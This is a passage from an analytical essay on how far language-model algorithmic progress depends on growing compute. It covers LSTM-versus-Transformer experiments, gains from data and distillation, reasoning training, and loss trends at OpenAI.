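A comparison of the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language models before 2017, showed a similar shortfall. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. Multiplying the gains measured for individual components predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×, a third less on a log scale. The proposed explanation is that modern components work well together, so putting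 one old part into a modern model creates a mismatch, and the resulting loss overstates the new part's value.

The 1.33× figure is the less certain of the two combined results. Gundlach and colleagues estimated both from lines fitted to many runs, but individual training curves give 2.7× for the modern Transformer over the Retro one and 5.9× over the LSTM. With either method, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. Estimates that multiply improvements from separate papers are therefore probably too high.

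### How the gap between LSTMs and Transformers grows

A gain of 7.9× is far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by the model sizes and the 40 training tokens per parameter.

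Power laws fitted to the best results at each level of compute, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, have exponents of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss of a modern Transformer but only 14% of an LSTM's. The exponent changed with the move from LSTMs to Transformers, but hardly at all with the post-2017 changes or the choice of optimiser.

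Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9× at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

Their other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more training text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and calculated, without running an experiment, how much compute a developer would waste by following the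 older advice. The calculated penalty is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7× at 10²³ FLOP.

They then combined everything at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023:

- Moving from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gives 352×.
- Switching to the Chinchilla rule gives 3.7×.
- All the scale-invariant changes together give 2.6×, most of it from an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which split a network into many parts and use only a few of them on each token.

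The reconstructed total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. Ho's figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times as large. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed total on a log scale.

The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and its result is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The estimate has also changed between versions of the paper. Their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives 6,930× for the same period, twice the latest figure. The first version extrapolated further, to a 2025 compute frontier of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper.

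The LSTM is the biggest unknown, because nobody has trained one anywhere near 10²² FLOP. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that similar effort might have found better ways to scale LSTMs. They used one layer because two did worse at every size they tried, but that is weak evidence about sizes a thousand times larger. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the reconstructed gain held up in all their sensitivity tests, but the exact multiplier is much less certain.

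### What the 88% means if compute stops growing

The 88% overstates the share of progress that a compute freeze would remove, because changing from an LSTM to a Transformer saves compute at every budget these experiments cover. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress at about 20× at a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a log scale, that is 37% of the 3,360× they find at 2023 budgets.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, makes the same comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP using the paper's earlier figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months, for a total gain of 21,400×, with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025. It doubled about every 13 months, for a gain of 155×, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rate at fixed compute is therefore 51% of the reconstructed rate with growing compute. Nearly all of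 the 155× gain comes from the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

The share rises with the level at which compute is frozen, from 37% at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 51% at 10¹⁸, though the two figures come from different versions of the paper. A scale-dependent method helps a developer more if they have a large compute budget, even if that budget never grows. If developers were still using LSTMs today and someone invented the Transformer, they would get its full advantage at today's scale as soon as they adopted it. A freeze would only stop that advantage from growing after adoption.

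### The choice of reference

Whether that later growth counts as progress depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, all using the same method but each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, because the gap widens as compute rises. Its advantage over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, stays at 2×, so efficiency growth by that measure is 0%. As in the earlier example of a steeper scaling line, the 63% growth would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

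The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts saves the same 2× at every scale. Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the saving instead grows with compute. One estimates a saving of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the studies are right, the series would also show growth against dense Transformers, but still none against an earlier member of the series, which also uses mixture-of-experts.

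A projection from today's models should therefore use today's methods as its reference. The frontier has already adopted Transformers, mixture-of-experts and a better balance between model size and data, so their growing advantage over older designs adds nothing when compute is flat. Only methods that developers have not yet adopted can raise the frontier, and their value depends on how much compute they save at the scale where compute stopped growing. The example leaves out new inventions, so it doesn't imply that this future gain is zero.

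### Whether small experiments can find the large gains

Developers can only adopt methods that someone has discovered, and discovery may depend on growing compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones. This is roughly the same distinction as scale-invariant and scale-dependent, though some compute-dependent methods hurt performance at small scale. The paper estimates each multiplier mostly from the paper that introduced the method. For example, the first Transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a translation model that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, which gives a multiplier of 23.

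| Innovation | Estimated multiplier | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1× | Dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67× | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1× | Independent |

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by one of the team, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to compute-dependent advances. The share is lower on a log scale. Multiplying the estimates in each class attributes 86–89% of the log gain to compute-dependent advances, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found by a different method. The two results are only partly independent, because the Transformer dominates both.

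The team's own experiments support the classification less well. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps, adding one innovation at a time. The three methods classified as compute-independent gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger. If that decline continued, the gains would disappear well before frontier scale, but two model sizes trained for a fixed number of steps are not enough to establish a trend. The gain from layer normalisation fell from 1.84× to 1.42× and the gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87× to 1.35×, so on this evidence neither is clearly independent of compute.

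The two compute-dependent methods they tested, sparse attention and multi-query attention, went from 0.52× and 0.67× in the smaller model to just under 1× in the larger. The multipliers for the larger model conflict with the printed losses, which are lower than the baseline's for both methods. By the team's definition, a lower loss should give a multiplier of at least 1. The losses would strengthen their case for sparse attention, which came close to rotary encoding. Multi-query attention is a poor test in any case, because it is meant to save memory when a trained model generates answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it among the advances that made long inputs practical.

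A more basic objection to the claim that the largest advances required large amounts of compute is that a method can save more compute at large scale and still show its promise in a small experiment. Sanderson and colleagues report that the runs that introduced the Transformer used between 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and even the larger figure is less than a ten-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. They also acknowledge that researchers showed mixture-of-experts was useful in fairly small models. Discovery depends on whether researchers can tell from small runs which methods will work in large ones.

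Josephson reports a related challenge from Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also pointed out that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments near frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips. This is a good reason to expect trouble if experiment compute shrank, but a weaker one if it only stopped growing, because laboratories would keep the chips they already use for such tests.

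Growth may still have helped because, as Forethought suggests, each new level of compute makes more methods worth finding and makes their benefits easier to see. Researchers who stayed at one level would gradually run out of methods to find, and past rates of progress would then overstate future ones. But Forethought also argues that past experience becomes a less reliable guide in both directions, since there may be more useful methods to find at 10²⁷ FLOP than there were at lower levels. No experiment has tested either possibility.

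### Adding the data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments exclude gains from better training data, one of the main ways developers have improved their models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

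At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by 12.0× over the six years, and better model recipes cut it by 3.7×. Multiplying these gives 44×, but comparing the 2019 data and recipe directly with those of 2025 gives 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. The shortfall resembles the one in the ablations, although Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They are referring to benchmark scores at one budget, where adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation. The effects on scores can add in this way even if the compute savings don't multiply.

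This is the most direct published measurement of pretraining progress at fixed compute, and 1.57× a year is 41% of the usual 3× on a log scale. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture many scale-dependent gains. They also think careful text filtering may matter less for large models, which would lower the frontier figure. They add that much model research has gone into keeping large training runs stable and within memory limits. This work made compute growth possible, and developers would need less of it if their largest runs stopped growing.

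### Comparing this year's methods with last year's

Davidson returned to the issue in November 2026 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, part of the debate over whether AI could accelerate its own progress on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates measured progress but argues that the size of the error depends on how often one changes the reference algorithm. The error is larger in a comparison with LSTMs, which includes many years of compute growth, than in a comparison with last year's methods, which includes only one.

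Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or 3.3×. Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of 10× a year inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

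To remove the effect of compute growth, the company would apply its 2026 methods at the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. The share of the 3.3× gain that remains is log 2.5 ÷ log 3.3, or about 76%.

One can replace the invented numbers with measured slopes. If the advantage of the year's new methods grows as compute to the power s, training compute grows by a factor g and the measured gain is m, then

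surviving share = 1 − s × log(g) ÷ log(m).

Using Davidson's numbers, s is about 0.26, while for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM it is about 0.39. Under the pessimistic assumption that every year's new methods were as scale-dependent as the Transformer and that compute grew 5× a year, the surviving share would be 43% for a measured gain of 3× and 73% for a gain of 10×. Scale dependence matters less when the measured gain is large because one year of compute growth can account for only a limited part of it.

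The same reasoning applies to the history that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The table below shows the gains from their algorithmic changes at different levels of compute and compares the yearly rates with the usual 3×. The calculation is new and inherits all the uncertainty of their extrapolation. The rows marked "at adoption" use 77× for the Transformer in 2017 and the 2023 value of 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction.

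| Starting point | Compute at which changes are valued | Total gain | Gain a year | Share of 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2023 budgets | 3,360× | 2.1× | 67% |
| LSTM, 2012–2023 | At adoption | 570× | 1.8× | 53% |
| LSTM, 2012–2023 | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20× | 1.3× | 25% |
| Transformer, 2017–2023 | At adoption | 10× | 1.5× | 34% |
| Transformer already using the Chinchilla rule, 2017–2023 | Any | 2.6× | 1.2× | 15% |

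Valuing each change at adoption still leaves a gain of 570×, which is 78% of the 3,360× on a log scale and close to Davidson's invented 76%. The starting point makes a bigger difference. The Transformer alone accounts for about two-thirds of the log gain in the second row, and the rate is only 1.2× to 1.5× a year in a period without a discovery of that size. These rates exclude gains from better data, which is probably the main reason they are lower than Patel and Han's 1.57×. For a projection, the chance of another discovery as large as the Transformer matters more than the correction for scale dependence.

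Davidson's 76% can't be used to correct the published rate of 3× a year, because that rate comes from a statistical fit over more than a decade of models, and nobody outside the companies knows how they calculate their internal figures. Davidson asks the companies to publish the necessary data, namely the scaling curve of last year's methods and the performance of this year's methods at last year's compute. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and a colleague, makes a similar case for opening up company data.

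Results at several smaller budgets would also help by showing how quickly the advantage grows with scale. Companies would have to disclose where the training data came from, since a clean test would use only data from people or from models trained within the old budget.

The comparison would also have to include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. None of the experiments above covers it, though it has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought expects its benefits to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce that success, but knows of no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. Until companies release such measurements, the experimental estimates apply only to pretraining.

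## Gains from data, distillation and reasoning training

The controlled experiments mostly tested changes to the pretraining of small models. Developers have also tuned their software to each generation of chips, paid experts to write training data, and trained models to reason at length before answering. Some of these changes would still improve the best model if compute stopped growing, while others only make existing abilities cheaper or eventually stop yielding gains.

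### Learning algorithms and hardware optimisation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts LLM improvements since 2018 into five categories: core learning algorithms, methods that make long inputs practical, optimisation for particular hardware, data, and changes that are hard to express as efficiency gains.

Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms have become less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes attributes 3× to mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5× to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× to tricks they left out. At 1.3× a year, learning algorithms would account for 24% of the usual estimate of 3× a year, measured on a log scale. These gains are the most likely to carry over to the frontier.

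The tally is a rough guess. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and raised the figure from 3–5× after readers objected. One reader, in a comment headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, counted more than 40 innovations, while the experiments included six. The reader credited a new optimiser, Muon, with about 2×, which is as much as Byrnes allowed for all the omitted tricks together. A co-author replied that the experiments covered only the period up to mid-2023, which leaves out Muon and several of the others.

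The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest running since 2024, offers a partial check. Contestants compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a total gain of roughly 30×. Because the starting code resembles GPT-2, Gundlach spreads this gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6× a year, or 43% of the usual 3× on a log scale. Contestants' methods gave nearly as large a gain when applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But contestants tune their code for a single target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to scale. The contest also misses methods that help only in large models.

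Hardware optimisation has a clearer limit, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. It includes FlashAttention, which speeds up part of the Transformer by moving less data through memory, and arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Byrnes thinks this work might speed up a careless first version 20-fold, and a version some months old perhaps threefold.

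Large training runs have stayed well below that peak. The comment on Byrnes's post lists utilisation of 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers had to keep working to keep utilisation at that level, since chips in larger clusters lose more time communicating. If clusters stopped growing, that effort could go into raising utilisation, but a developer already at 40% has at most a factor of 2.5 left. That gain is available only if the freeze applies to chips, because under a limit on the number of operations, higher utilisation would only make a run reach the limit sooner.

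Methods for long inputs are harder to judge. Byrnes considers them very important but gives no multiplier. They let a model work with more text in the same memory, so they can extend what the best model does without a larger training run.

### Amodei's fourfold estimate

Some industry estimates may be so much higher because they count the same gains under both hardware and algorithms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He guesses that together they amount to about 4× a year.

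Algorithmic gains of 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000×, and finds even that implausible for a field that has used Transformers throughout that period. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more, and utilisation falls to 40% because the bigger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, Byrnes suspects Amodei would count this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice.

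Amodei's wording gives some support to this suspicion. The multipliers are savings in dollars, and Amodei writes that new generations of hardware shift the curve in the same way. If the 4× includes hardware whose cost per operation falls 30% a year, about 3× is left for everything else.

Amodei's guess was for 2025, so it needn't hold for the previous seven years. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up much, since researchers should find the easiest improvements first. But more researchers are now looking, and Amodei can see results that Anthropic doesn't publish. The estimate also leaves out reasoning training, which Amodei treats as a separate paradigm change.

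### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper

Byrnes tests the categories on nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, after three hours of training on one machine with eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. The table below shows how Byrnes suggests splitting this fall among the categories. The last column adds what each part would contribute at flat compute.

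| Source of the saving | Factor | Value to the frontier at flat compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | None if the number of operations is fixed |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | Full, if the methods work in large models |
| Hardware optimisation | 2.5× | Limited by the peak speed of the chips |
| Better data | 8× | Full, if large models benefit as much |

Algorithms and data together give 40×, or 1.7× a year, which is 48% of the usual 3× a year on a log scale. Byrnes chose the factors to show that the categories could together account for 600×, so they are more an illustration than a measurement. Nanochat also reproduces only the ability of a 2019 model.

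The factor for data probably overstates future gains. Gundlach points out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text perhaps ten or twenty times, while newer versions see each text once. Some of the saving therefore came from having more text and using it sensibly, and developers can eliminate that repetition only once. Gundlach puts the gain from better text alone, with the amount held fixed, at 2–4×.

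### The case that most progress comes from data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

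Millidge was writing from experience and had no measurements, but he proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a version of this experiment a year later, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and found a larger gain from data than from model recipes.

That result supports Millidge for small models, though the data gains it measured can't continue indefinitely. Most of the text collections were different selections from one archive of web pages, Common Crawl, which contains a limited amount of good text. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would mean training them on the same pages dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. At flat compute, the amount of text models need would at least stop outgrowing the supply of good text.

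The measured value of data also depends heavily on the test. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText in Patel and Han's runs. They suspect little of this material helps with benchmarks written in ordinary web prose. Gundlach finds the data thesis more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath than for language modelling in general.

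Even a large efficiency gain can be hard to attribute to either data or algorithms. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. A commenter cited this against Byrnes as a gain made without distillation or targeted data. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation fits, and either kind of advantage could help a frontier model.

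### New data and copied data

For a projection at flat compute, the source of the data matters more. Copying a stronger model's answers is a catch-up gain. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, but it could not have existed without BERT. Byrnes thinks distillation also explains most of the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model of given quality. Developers can distil better small models as the best models improve, so these savings would also end if the best models stopped improving.

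Experts can teach models skills that no model has yet. Millidge describes companies that pay doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked reasoning, and build copies of websites, terminals and file systems for models to practise in. In mid-2025, Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that sell such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Byrnes argues that companies wouldn't spend billions on expert data unless it improved their best models. This spending could continue during a compute freeze, although running the training environments also takes compute.

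Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data developers can readily obtain from experts or from things people have built. Developers can get data up to this ceiling by recording an accountant at work or asking a model to rebuild an existing program, but going further requires creating better examples than any that exist. Training environments can pass the ceiling because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought still expects progress to slow once, when data passes the ceiling, but concedes that data in many fields is already close to it. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

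Some synthetic data falls between copying and new expertise. Developers can have a model work on a problem for a long time, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model to produce them more quickly. The teacher is then the same model with more inference compute, so the student can outperform the original model. How much this can improve models with training compute held flat depends on whether inference compute is held flat too.

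*Beyond Compression* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on mathematical reasoning, distillation alone let models solve hard problems that their base models could not. This result does not contradict the ceiling on copying, because it compares the student with itself before training, not with its teacher.

### What reasoning training was worth

Byrnes counts reasoning training among the changes that are hard to express as efficiency gains, along with training on human feedback, tool use and image handling. A reader objected that reasoning training does save compute, because a small model that has it can match a larger one that doesn't.

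Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already estimated that saving in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9× as much. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, and a similar comparison between two Claude models, the central estimate was around 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. This is the best-documented case of a large gain with little extra training compute, and it counts as frontier progress because OpenAI had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

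The gain required a lot of inference compute. With its extended reasoning turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning. On a log scale, half of a tenfold gain is about 3×, which is perhaps what a developer could expect if inference compute were also frozen. That developer would still need compute for somewhat longer answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken, showed essentially no improvement.

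### Whether the gain repeats

Later models kept improving after the first jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best-fitting curve had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, after which those models improved two to three times as fast as others. These three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

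Developers were increasing both inference compute and reinforcement learning (RL) compute during the faster trend, so it doesn't measure progress at flat compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

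Such increases were possible because RL began as a tiny part of training. RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. A developer who started from that ratio and then split the same total evenly between the two stages would have about 14 times as much compute for RL. Moving the remaining pretraining compute to RL would then only double it.

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. By that ratio, the 14-fold increase in RL compute is worth less than a fourfold increase in inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly and that there is little data on RL scaling. The falling cost is a catch-up gain and wouldn't move the frontier, but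 the shortage of data is a good reason to distrust Ord's exact ratio.

Better RL methods could still help once the compute is fixed. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted each training run with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

where R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the run approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs. Most of the changes they tested mainly affected the speed of the climb. A few raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61. If a developer's budget ends well before the ceiling, faster methods raise the final result as well. Near the ceiling, only a higher A helps.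 Larger models also had higher ceilings, so part of what RL can achieve depends on scale.

Most RL runs seem to stop well before scores plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears very late, and that until then each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. A developer with flat compute would have to get those gains from better methods or better practice tasks.

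Pretraining also limits the returns from RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and varied how they divided a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster during RL. With the budget frozen, developers can gain from finding the best division only once, and later gains have to come from elsewhere.

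Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches new skills or brings out ones the model already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL on mathematics selects among reasoning patterns in the pretraining data, and observed no new patterns. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught the model to format its answers, but another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. On hard puzzles, Shen and colleagues saw RL bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, although it sometimes reinforced wrong moves too.

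The difficulty of the practice tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL produced real improvement only when the tasks were at the edge of the model's competence, and little when they were much too easy or too hard. If this holds for frontier models, developers would need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve. The experiments used small models in controlled settings, so they are weak evidence about what long RL runs on frontier models can achieve.

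By a rough calculation, the rate of progress depends heavily on how often something like reasoning training comes along. Patel and Han's joint rate for data and model recipes was 1.57× a year from 2019 to 2025, and reasoning training arrived once in those six years. Spreading its 10× gain over the period raises the rate to 2.3× a year, or 76% of the usual 3× a year on a log scale. If inference is held fixed, the gain from reasoning training is 3× instead of 10×, and the combined rate is 1.9× a year, or 59%. Without another such discovery, the rate is 1.57× a year, or 41%.

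### Do the gains compound?

Multiplying gains like this assumes that they build on one another. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argues that many don't. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it doesn't have a thousand times as much fruit. He thinks much algorithmic progress works this way, because each gain applies to the models and benchmarks of its time. A better text filter stops helping when models grow and need more text. Training data written for one benchmark adds little once developers care about another. If models come to learn most of their useful skills through RL, past savings in pretraining may matter less.

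Nesov prefers to compare old and new methods in the same setting. In one such comparison, not counting mixture-of-experts, an improved Transformer was about 5× as efficient as the original after six years. That is about 1.3× a year, the same as Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms.

The reply to Nesov was that most recognised improvements have kept working at larger scales, including the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and probably RL for reasoning. Comparisons of individual models in the appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* also suggest that gains can compound for at least three years. In some of them, efficiency improved about 4× a year, though one of these comparisons covered little more than a year. The comparisons are enough to show that compounding happens, but there are too few to show how common it is.

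Flat compute would remove one of Nesov's reasons for expecting gains to expire. Developers discard some methods because those methods stop working as models get larger. If models stayed the same size, developers could keep using a filter or training trick that works only at that size, and these methods might accumulate for longer than they do now. Gains tied to a particular benchmark would still lose their value when developers moved on to other tasks.

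## How fast the leading labs' models improved in 2025 and 2026

No leading lab has held its compute flat, so nobody has directly tested how much progress would continue if one did. But the labs increased some kinds of compute much faster than others, and in a few periods one kind barely grew while the models kept improving. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released internal data covering some of those periods.

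Labs use compute for pretraining, post-training, experiments and inference. A lab can hold one of these flat and still benefit from growth in the other three, so it matters which kind grew.

### GPT-5 and the larger model before it

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It still set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. GPT-5 scored 150.0, up from 147.5 for OpenAI's o3-pro in June. xAI's Grok 4, released between o3-pro and GPT-5, had the largest training run Epoch AI lists but is not among the record-setting models.

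GPT-5 is the clearest case of the frontier advancing without a bigger training run. It counts as a real gain under the mildest version of flat compute, but it is harder to count under stricter versions because OpenAI was spending more on reinforcement learning and letting its models write longer answers. GPT-4.5 may also have contributed, since Ho's team suspected that o3 was partly distilled from it, and GPT-5 could have been too. Distillation alone can't explain why GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5, but without GPT-4.5 the field might have reached GPT-5 later.

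Epoch AI did not expect the exception to last. In the title of its September 2025 article on the two models, it wrote that GPT-6 "probably won't" use less compute than GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text they have not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in the post that developers use this measure to agree on common safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss in scaling laws. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

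According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the models gave the right token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of that improvement is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, an ordinary scaling law would predict a smaller fall each year, because the reducible loss shrinks by a constant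 percentage.

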